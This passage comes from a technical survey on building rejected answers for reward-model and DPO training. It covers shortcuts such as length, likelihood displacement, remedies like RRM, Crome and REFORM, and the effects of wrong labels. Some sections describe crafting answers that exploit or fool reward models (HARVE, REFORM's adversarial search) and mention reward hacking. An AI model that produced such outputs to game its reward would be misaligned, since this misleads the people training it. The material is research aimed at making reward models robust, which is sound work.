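Plausible mistakes were the only rejected solutions that raised the average score of all three policies, but the gains were just 0.3 to 0.6 points. The published averages are different because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The paper's headline gain of 2.03 points is over further training on wrong solutions, not over reinforcement learning alone. Without one test of school science questions, the larger Qwen model's average would be slightly lower after DPO than before.

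An experiment on the original Qwen model, without the earlier reinforcement learning, gives clearer support for making rejected answers plausible. DPO with the full method raised the model's mathematics average from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the generator's bonus from the reward model, DPO lowered the average to 32.3. Without the requirement that the generator's solutions be wrong, DPO lowered it to 27.0, probably because many of the rejected solutions were correct.

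Di and colleagues trained only policies on these solutions, but the solutions would also be an obvious way to improve the reward model, which gave many of the plausible mistakes positive scores similar to those of correct solutions. In one example, it scored a wrong solution 3.34 and a correct one 3.21. However, the generator's mistakes were mostly false facts and misapplied theorems, while ordinary wrong solutions more often contained faulty logic. A reward model trained only on the generator's mistakes might therefore become better at checking theorems but not at detecting the errors that policies usually make.

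### Which of many samples to reject

A developer who samples many answers can control the quality gap by choosing which one to reject. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They selected seven answers for each prompt: the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean score, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings.

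The best rejected answer was usually the one at μ − 2σ, paired with either the answer at μ + 2σ or the highest-scoring one. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%, so a very small gap was much worse than a very large one. Training loss was lowest when the highest-scoring answer was paired with the lowest, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the policies overfitted these easy pairs.

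In practice, they recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and preferring the highest-scoring of all the samples. They describe the lowest of five as a substitute for μ − 2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, it will average only about 1.2σ below the mean. With 400 samples, this method gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for using the highest and lowest of all 400. However, earlier researchers had reported 48.2% for using the highest and lowest of five, so most of the benefit came from avoiding extreme rejected answers.

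West-of-N, which trained separate reward models, got its best results by pairing the best of 64 samples with the worst. Some developers of DPO data also favour large gaps. For questions about images, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires the rejected answer to have definite flaws and then keeps the four pairs with the largest difference in score. This selection makes wrong labels less likely but leaves out many subtle mistakes.

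### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao and colleagues found that the most difficult pairs can make a policy worse. Recording exactly when a model learns each pair takes a lot of computation, so they estimated difficulty from the DPO loss on pairs that a model had not trained on. Training on the easiest half of a widely used dataset raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

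Difficult pairs could be harmful because many have wrong labels. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, but performance still declined when training reached them. They concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The test rules out the possibility that nearly all of these labels were wrong, but many still could have been. If 30% were wrong, for instance, reversing every label would make 70% wrong.

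Their explanation is that the pairs were too difficult for the models. In an experiment with three Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion one. If this trend continues, a limit based on small models will be too strict for current ones.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two answers' ratings. DPO worked better on 5,000 pairs with large gaps than on 5,000 with small ones. The small-gap pairs became useful when the researchers trained the policy to imitate the preferred answers without using the rejected ones. This shows that the preferred answers were worth imitating, but it doesn't show that the comparisons were informative. A reward model learns only from comparisons, so it could not benefit in the same way.

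### How similar answers can backfire in DPO

DPO has a particular problem when the two answers are similar. Its loss depends on how much more probable the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall even if both become less probable. Suppose a policy gives two similar answers a probability of 0.4 each and all other answers 0.2 in total. If training lowers the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.02, the loss falls because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the total probability of the other answers rises from 0.2 to 0.78.

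Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it can happen with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

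*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) helps to explain this with a simplified policy that chooses each word independently and ignores order. If the preferred answer is "2 hours 35 minutes" and the rejected one is "2 hours 45 minutes", the words they share cancel out, so DPO raises the probability of "35" and lowers that of "45". With enough training, the most likely answer becomes "35 35 35 35", and the probability of the preferred answer approaches zero.

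Real language models take account of order, and the wording alone does not predict which pairs cause the problem. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found a better predictor in the network's internal representations. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of these representations over all positions in the preferred and rejected answers. Their similarity score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where the dot product is large if the two sums point in the same direction. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall in the preferred answer's probability. Removing them prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a term to the loss that rewards imitation of the preferred answer.

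*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely prevented the preferred answer from becoming less probable, although the policy still got worse at tasks outside its training. Displacement is especially harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several researchers have found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

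A separate reward model cannot fail in this way, because its scores do not have to add up to one. Training can lower the scores of "No" and "Never" by the same amount, keeping their order, without raising the score of "Yes". Training on "No" and "Never" could still raise the score of "Yes", because the same network scores all three answers. This would be an ordinary generalisation error, which training on a pair that compares "No" with "Yes" could correct.

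Gao, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues all trained policies with DPO, so likelihood displacement may explain some of the harm they found from close or difficult pairs. Their results are therefore a weak reason to remove near misses from a reward model's training data. A developer who uses the same pairs for a reward model and for DPO could keep near misses with well-checked labels for the reward model, and remove pairs whose two answers have very similar internal representations before DPO.

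## Reward models that learn signs of how the pair was made

A shortcut is a feature that separates preferred from rejected answers in the training data but does not make an answer better. Length was a shortcut in several of the datasets above, including Olmo 3's, and bold type was another. A reward model that relies on a shortcut can rank all its training pairs correctly without learning anything about quality.

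### A dataset in which length gives the answer away

Suppose a developer builds 100 preference pairs from timetable questions. In every pair, the preferred answer is correct and the rejected answer is wrong. The correct answer is longer in 95 pairs and shorter in 5.

Counting words is easier than checking a subtraction, so training may find length first. A reward model that uses only length does best by giving the longer answer a 95% chance of being preferred, which takes a margin of log 19 = 2.94. Its average loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores all answers equally. Each pair still pulls the model towards checking correctness, in proportion to the pair's weight in the update. That weight is 0.05 for each of the 95 ordinary pairs and 0.95 for each of the 5 exceptions, so

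average pull towards correctness = (95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.095

The pull toward learning subtraction was 0.5 before the model learned about length. It has since fallen by about four-fifths, and half of what remains comes from five pairs. A developer who suspects label errors and removes the pairs that the reward model ranks against their label would remove exactly those five.

If the correct answer were longer in all 100 pairs, the data could not separate the two explanations. The margin in every pair would be the weight on correctness plus the weight on length, so weights of 3 and 0 would fit exactly as well as weights of 0 and 3. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *RRM* for any cue that is perfectly correlated with quality.

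Collecting more pairs in the same way does not solve the problem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO for simple policies that weigh a list of features, and found two ways for a cue to gain weight. Preferred answers may have more of the cue on average, or the cue may vary together with a real quality, so that training gives it some of the weight that belongs to that quality. Both depend on how the pairs are made rather than on how many there are.

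It is unclear how strong the association has to be. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on data where a cue in the prompt often coincided with one type of task. The agents clearly relied on the cue when it matched the task in at least 80% of examples, but hardly at all at 70% or below. Reward models may learn from weaker associations. In Liu and colleagues' training data, the preferred answer was longer in only about 60% of pairs. Yet when an ordinary reward model picked the best of 64 answers, its choices averaged 2,992 characters, compared with 1,770 for a model trained with their remedy.

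### Why held-out pairs do not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs that they set aside before training. These pairs come from the same method, so they contain the same shortcut. The table compares a model that only measures length with one that checks the arithmetic but makes a mistake on one pair in ten:

| Test pairs | Measures length | Checks arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
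| Held out from the same dataset | 95% | 90% |
| Length unrelated to correctness | 50% | 90% |
| Correct answer always shorter | 0% | 90% |

A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would choose the wrong one.

Real reward models show a milder version of this. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model in the ordinary way and two with remedies for shortcuts, RRM and their own method, Crome. On held-out pairs, all three were between 74.0% and 74.8% accurate, with Crome the lowest. On a test with reworded prompts and answers, the ordinary model scored 61.5%, RRM 65.7% and Crome 69.8%.

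### Tests that can reveal one

A developer can test for shortcuts by removing the question, or replacing it with an unrelated one, and checking whether the reward model still picks the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues suggest using this test to estimate how much the answers' own features bias the preference. The meaning of the result depends on how the rejected answer was made. If it is a good answer to a different question, nobody should be able to identify the preferred answer without the prompt, so any accuracy above 50% is evidence of a shortcut. But a careful reader can spot a subtraction error without seeing the question, so if the rejected answer contains one, some accuracy above 50% is legitimate.

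Testing a reward model on rejected answers made by a different method can show whether it learned signs of how the pair was made. For example, a model trained on solutions with damaged digits can be tested on wrong solutions that a policy wrote itself. Both sets should contain the same kind of fault, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model never learned about the new fault. Coherence models that were almost perfect on shuffled articles failed a similar test, misjudging a third of real summaries.

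**One test is to rewrite the answers without changing their quality.** reWordBench, described above, does this to the pairs in RewardBench. It puts spaces around punctuation, adds a random Twitter handle, renames the variables in a program, or translates a text into Spanish and back. A good reward model should rank each pair the same way as before. Some changes, such as deleting a random word, can alter the meaning, so even a perfect model might score slightly lower. The original data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test from its description.

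Public benchmarks have shortcuts too, so switching to another one is not a reliable substitute. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the labels. On safety questions, one type of apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared, and on factual questions, headings were a strong cue. An average score can also hide a specific weakness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one designed to exploit reward models in one of 13 ways, and found severe failures on some types.

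### Editing answers to see what a reward model responds to

These tests show that something is wrong but not always what. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, looked for the reasons behind a preference by editing the answers:

1. Take a pair that the reward model has ranked, and a list of 15 attributes, such as correctness, relevance, harmlessness and verbosity.
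2. For each attribute, ask GPT-4o to find the words in the answer that bear on it.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer to make it worse in that attribute, mainly by changing those words. Do the reverse for the rejected answer.
4. Compare each edited answer with the other original answer, and record whether the preference flips.

If making answers more harmful flips most preferences but making them vaguer flips few, the reward model is more sensitive to harm than to vagueness. The flip rate also depends on how far apart the two original scores were, so it is most useful for comparing models on the same pairs.

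In one example, the user asks who owns a phone number. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the reply that kept the owner's details private, so both would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. One model's preference flipped when the reply became less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive, among other changes, while the other's flipped only when the reply became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that only the second model's preference rested mainly on privacy.

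The second model rightly preferred a reply that declined to help with betting on dog fights, but it scored that reply higher after GPT-4o edited it to add disrespectful language or false information. These reward models had only 0.4 billion parameters, but two models with 8 billion also preferred some disrespectful edits.

### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

Many remedies target a fixed list of shortcuts, a limitation that *DynaCF* (2026) points out. A developer can penalise length, for instance, but only after noticing that length is a problem. Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, needs no such list. For each prompt, it borrows the preferred and rejected answers from two other prompts chosen at random, and labels the new pairs by rule:

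- An answer written for this prompt beats a borrowed one. This gives eight pairs.
- Two borrowed answers tie. This gives six pairs.

When the prompt is the question about trains, a long, neatly formatted answer about growing tomatoes now loses to a short answer about trains and ties with a short answer about tax. Length, formatting and any other features unrelated to the prompt, including ones nobody has noticed, therefore predict the label less well.

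Most of these pairs are very easy. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 1 for the better answer and 0.5 for a tie. This increased the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

| Reward model from Gemma 2 9B | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
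|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The large gain on hard chat questions may partly reflect the test itself, because about half of the questions check whether a model can detect an answer to a different question, which RRM trains it to do. An experiment with a planted shortcut gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of preferred answers before training, then to some of the candidates that the reward model had to choose from. The RRM model picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. Policies trained with RRM also wrote shorter answers and won 52.5% of comparisons after adjusting for length, against 33.5% for policies trained with the ordinary model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the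 method effective.

The ties contributed little. Removing them lowered the adjusted win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised the score on another chat benchmark. Most of the benefit apparently came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one.

Like pairs made with altered questions, these pairs train the reward model to judge relevance more than correctness. The rule also assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. If the prompt asks for help with a crime and the rejected answer provides that help, RRM labels that answer as better than a harmless, unrelated text about tomatoes.

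*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward model's score to the prompt without adding pairs. The researchers train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer, and use the decoder's errors to guide the reward model's training. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. However, a wrong answer can also make the question obvious.

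### Crome: changing one quality at a time

Crome aims to teach what makes one relevant answer better than another. Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 preference pairs and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers:

1. Show the language model a question with its two answers, and ask for the five qualities that matter most.
2. For each quality, rewrite the preferred answer so that it is worse in that respect and otherwise as similar as possible. The original beats the rewritten version.
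3. For each quality, rewrite the rejected answer so that it is better in that respect. The rewritten version beats the original.
4. Take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, put them under an unrelated question, and label them as ties.
5. Discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets nearly right, using the same limit of 0.2 as RRM.

This produces about ten rewritten pairs for each original one, and the final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original. The tied pairs have their own loss:

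loss = −½ [log σ(margin) + log σ(−margin)]

It is lowest when the margin is zero, so training pushes the two scores together.

Crome uses ties because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. If the model makes the train solution less clear by deleting a step, the solution also becomes shorter, and the reward model could learn to penalise shortness. Crome then pairs the same two solutions with a request for a poem about a goldfish. Neither solution answers that request, so the tie teaches the reward model not to reward length alone.

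The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models that score each answer separately:

| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome also led for models that read both answers together. Its advantage over RRM was largest on safety, at 6 to 12 points. On the hard chat questions, RRM was ahead in three of the six comparisons, as one might expect from its training on relevance. RRM also takes far fewer resources because it needs no new text, whereas Crome needs about 600,000 rewritten answers.

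Srivastava and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of several answers, which gives a shortcut more chances to cause a bad choice. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than RRM's in 45% of cases, worse in 22%, and tied in the rest. For harmful requests, the chosen answer was harmful less often with Crome (39.4%) than with ordinary training (42.1%), but Crome's rate was 32.2% with just two answers. Choosing from more answers made the result less safe with every reward model, so Crome only reduced the problem.

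The ties clearly helped in Crome, unlike in RRM. The version without ties did worse on both RewardBench and reWordBench than every version with them. This may be because RRM's other pairs already balance length and style, while Crome depends on the ties to do this.

Srivastava and colleagues tried two other kinds of tie. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase, and the other rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one in quality while keeping its own style. The second kind did best on reWordBench, and ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting require the language model to keep quality exactly the same, but Srivastava and colleagues found that it did this imperfectly.

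### When the language model names or changes the wrong thing

Crome needs a correct list of qualities, although it doesn't need a list of shortcuts. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, the user asks for a table with two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities. Format belongs there because the user asked for a table. But the same paper names formatting and length as typical shortcuts, and if a language model listed format and conciseness for most questions, Crome would train the reward model to use those shortcuts. Gemini's notes on the example even list "omission of essential details or context" as a way to increase conciseness.

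The rewrites in the example are flawed too. To make the answer less clear, Gemini removed the example about forests and the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat, so the new version is also shorter and less complete. To make the answer less accurate, Gemini inserted several errors at once, including a closing claim that the two causes "are really the same thing", which a competent policy would be unlikely to write.

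Crome's lead over RRM shrank when the smaller open model Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini. For reward models that read both answers together, it fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's strength lies in its causal method, but at least half of the original lead came from the better language model.

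### Which ties help, and which are false

A tied pair moves the reward model's parameters in proportion to σ(margin) − ½. If the model already gives both answers the same score, the tie has no effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests keeping the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this is the best choice on average for a developer who can see only the margins. Some individual ties still do harm, because cues are correlated and reducing the weight on one can increase the weight on another.

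They tested the idea by training a small Llama model with DPO on data with a known shortcut, then reversing the shortcut in the test. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends on price, distance and stars, but irrelevant details such as the age of the building also predict it during training. In the other task, the safe answer is better and usually has more emojis. Each test used 500 ties:

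| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The researchers knew the shortcuts here, so they could build perfect ties by changing only the irrelevant details or removing the emojis. They leave open how to build reliable ties for ordinary preference data.

Selecting ties with large margins favours false ties, where one answer is actually better, much as discarding easy pairs favours wrong labels. A good reward model scores the better answer higher, so the pair has a large margin and is kept. Crome's filter has this effect because it keeps a tie only if the ordinary model's margin is above about 0.85 in either direction.

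Labelling two answers as tied can also be wrong when the question is unrelated to both. Suppose one answer explains how to make a weapon and the other politely refuses. Both are irrelevant to a question about trains, but most people would still prefer the refusal. A solution with a visible arithmetic error is also arguably worse than a correct one, even if the question asks for neither. Such ties might explain why RRM lowered accuracy on reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason, that style matters less in mathematics and programming. But Crome uses similar ties and improved both safety and reasoning, so any harm from them was smaller than the benefit of its other pairs.

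A developer could instead have a careful judge find answers of equal quality. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked what happens if the judge recognises only what looks good on close inspection. The reply was that tie training cannot take a model beyond that standard, but it can still reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance.

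### REFORM: searching for the reward model's own mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid naming either qualities or shortcuts. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find answers that it scores wrongly:

1. Train a reward model, and select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. Earlier work suggests that these influence the model most.
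2. Write a new good answer that gets a low score. A policy trained on the preferences proposes likely next words, and the search picks the one that most lowers the reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent.
3. Write a new bad answer that gets a high score. This time, the policy has trained on reversed preferences, and the search picks words that raise the reward.
4. Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a new bad one only if it scores above the original preferred answer.
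5. Add these pairs with the intended labels, and train the reward model again from scratch.

In one illustration, a reward model gives a low score to a refusal to explain how to make a bomb because some of the words are in capitals. Adding that refusal to the training data as a preferred answer teaches the model to ignore the capitals.

REFORM adds two new answers for each selected pair, which enlarges the dataset by only about 10%. For one set of 42,537 human-labelled pairs, REFORM's training set had 46,790 pairs and RRM's had 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang changed the test answers in four ways: padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words and capitalising harmful words. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of RRM or ordinary training, but it did slightly worse with capitals. On unchanged answers, its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower on one dataset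 and 1.7 points lower on the other, or about three and nine of the 512 test pairs in each.

The search can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to list. In a 2026 workshop version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search exploited a Qwen reward model's weakness on text in several languages, a weakness the Mistral model did not share. Edits based on a list of attributes, like those of Jiang and colleagues, also found bad answers with high scores but did poorly at finding good answers with low scores.

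REFORM's labels depend on its two policies. The policy trained on reversed preferences will sometimes write a good answer, which REFORM labels as bad. If the reward model rightly gives that answer a high score, step 4 wrongly treats the score as a mistake and keeps the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to measure how often the new answers were as good or bad as intended, but they trained on the answers without human checks. They suggest optional human labelling, which would catch such errors but bring back some of the cost that construction is meant to avoid.

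## Wrong labels: how common they are and what they do

REFORM can add a good answer to the training data labeled as a bad one, and every other way of obtaining rejected answers also produces some wrong labels. The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are, but even more on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random flips, close pairs and patterns

Wrong labels come in three kinds:

- Random flips occur at the same rate in every pair, whatever it contains. An annotator who clicks the wrong button one time in fifty produces them.
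- Errors on close pairs become more common as the two answers get closer in quality.
- Errors tied to a feature depend on something in the prompt or the answers, such as length, notation or the kind of edit a program made.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for many errors on close pairs. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, annotators choose the worse answer with probability σ(−true margin), which is 45% for a true margin of 0.2, 10% for 2.2 and 2% for 4. A reward model that fits these choices learns the right margins, because the loss is based on the same probabilities. Close pairs need a correction only if the judge errs more often than the formula predicts.

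| Source of the rejected answer | Typical wrong label | Main kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, human judge | A careless click, or a poor choice between similar answers | Random flips and close pairs |
| Sampling, model judge | A better answer loses because it is not a list | Tied to a feature |
| Sampling, rule-based checker | A correct answer loses because of its notation | Tied to a feature |
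| Request for a bad answer | The model refuses, and the refusal becomes the rejected answer | Tied to a feature |
| Answer to a different question | Both questions have the same answer | Tied to a feature |
| Weaker model | The weaker model's answer is just as good or better | Close pairs, but always in favour of the stronger model's style |
| Damaged answer | "2 hours 35 minutes" becomes "155 minutes" | Tied to a feature |
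| Changed order | The steps do not depend on each other | Tied to a feature |

Failed constructions therefore rarely look like random flips.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags an example when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

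| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures are a poor guide to how many preference pairs are wrong, because Pan and colleagues' method works with single answers, each labelled good or bad. The first three datasets contain ratings of single answers, which are easy to convert into such labels. HH-RLHF (conversations from Anthropic) and SHP (Reddit replies) instead record which of two answers people preferred, so the researchers presumably counted preferred answers as good and rejected ones as bad.

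A classifier that judges each answer alone can flag a preference label that is correct. Suppose a bare "2 hours 35 minutes" is rejected in favor of the same answer with clear working. The bare answer is correct, so the classifier may well flag it as wrongly labeled bad, but the preference label is fine. If the share of flagged labels is close to one half, that may simply mean that the classifier could not predict the labels from single answers.

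The low figures are no more conclusive, because Cleanlab is least likely to find errors that follow a pattern. If a language model consistently rates long answers too highly, a classifier trained on those ratings will learn to do the same and is unlikely to flag the ratings as wrong.

An older estimate deals with pairs directly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, had reward models vote on the labels in HH-RLHF:

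1. Train ten reward models on the same pairs, in a different random order each time.
2. Calculate each pair's margin under all ten models, and take the average. The researchers call this the preference strength.
3. Treat a clearly negative average as a sign of a wrong label, and an average near zero as a sign that the pair is ambiguous.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though all ten had trained on those pairs. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The preferred answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer gives several sensible strategies. The average margin for this pair was −5.86, and the label is almost certainly wrong.

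To check the votes, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The votes clearly identify many wrong labels, but much of the 25% lies close to zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the original label only about half the time. The ten models also learned from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake about a correct label, and GPT-4 may make it too.

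Fewer than 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are random flips. At 39%, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the recorded labels on new pairs, but Wang and colleagues' reward models matched more than two-thirds. Their accuracy doesn't rule out a higher rate of errors that follow a pattern, because a reward model can learn to predict those.

### Random flips shrink the margin but keep the order

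Take a pair in which 90% of people would prefer answer A, so that p = 0.9 and the true margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With a flip rate of 0.2, the observed probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74, and a reward model that fits it learns a margin of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The margin has fallen by more than half, but A still scores higher. This holds for every pair, because the formula for random flips can also be written as

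observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, both sides have the same sign as p − ½.

| Flip rate | Observed probability | Fitted margin | Pairs needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

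The last column uses a result from Chowdhury and colleagues, who prove that their version of DPO for flipped labels needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs for the same guarantee. Random flips would never change a ranking if data were unlimited, but the more flips a fixed dataset contains, the less information it provides for learning the ranking.

Shen, Sharma and Qin tested this in 2024 by flipping a random share of the training labels in four public datasets. The table gives the share of its best accuracy that each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped:

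| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The researchers conclude that flips hardly affect accuracy until they reach 30% to 40% of the labels. That is a generous reading of the table, because if a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it means an accuracy of 55%, not far above guessing. But most of the losses are small given how many labels are wrong, which is what we would expect if flips mostly leave the order unchanged.

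Confidence changed much more. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half, just as the fitted margins in the earlier table move towards zero. For UltraFeedback, the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30%. By this measure the flips improved the reward model, but only because the original model was overconfident and the flips happened to cancel some of that overconfidence without adding any information about which answers are good.

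Probabilities moved towards one half faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, a set of votes on chatbot answers, than for the other datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more wrong labels to begin with. Under the formula, that could explain the faster change, because existing errors and added flips compound. If 20% of the labels are already wrong and an experimenter flips a random 30%, the factors of 1 − 2ε multiply to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which corresponds to 38% of the labels being wrong.

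*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a reward model trained on graded preferences. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones (a flip rate of about 25%) lowered the model's RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. With only random labels, accuracy was 53.2%. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, probably because people agree more strongly about them. At a flip rate of 25%, a pair with p = 0.99 still has an observed probability of 0.745, while one with p = 0.6 drops to 0.55.

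Experiments like these provide little evidence about errors that follow a pattern. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure as choosing a fixed share of pairs uniformly at random and swapping their labels. The procedure is meant to represent noisy, subjective and contradictory human annotation, but it produces only random errors, which are the easiest kind for reward models to tolerate.

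### Errors tied to a feature can reverse the order

Suppose a judge is biased toward long answers. It reverses the labels on 80% of the pairs in which the better answer is much shorter, and on 2% of the rest. If a tenth of the pairs are of the first kind, the overall flip rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8%. Judging by the flipping experiment, that rate should be harmless.

But for a short answer that 90% of people prefer, the observed probability is (1 − 1.6) × 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.26, and the fitted margin is −1.05. The reward model scores the worse answer higher in a tenth of all pairs, and more labels from the same judge only make this error more certain.

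Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a formula for the limit of what more labels can do. If a developer trains only on labels from an AI judge, the expected squared error in the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters, is

error = B² + s² / N

where N is the number of AI-labelled pairs in the step, s² measures how much the gradient varies from pair to pair, and B is the size of the judge's systematic bias. Suppose B² is 0.01 and s² is 1. With 100 pairs the error is 0.02, with 10,000 it is 0.0101, and it never falls below 0.01. Random errors contribute to the term that shrinks, and a preference for length or flattery contributes to the term that doesn't.

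Failed constructions can be worse than a biased judge, because the same failure may produce the same label every time. If a program converts trip lengths to minutes and always labels the converted version as rejected, the observed probability of preferring "2 hours 35 minutes" to "155 minutes" is 1. Readers may not care which form they get, so the true margin could be zero, but the loss keeps falling as the reward model penalises minutes more heavily.

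### Dropping or flipping suspect pairs

The simplest remedy is to remove or reverse the labels that look wrong. With Wang and colleagues' votes, a developer would sort the pairs by preference strength, choose a cutoff, and either drop the pairs below it or flip their labels.

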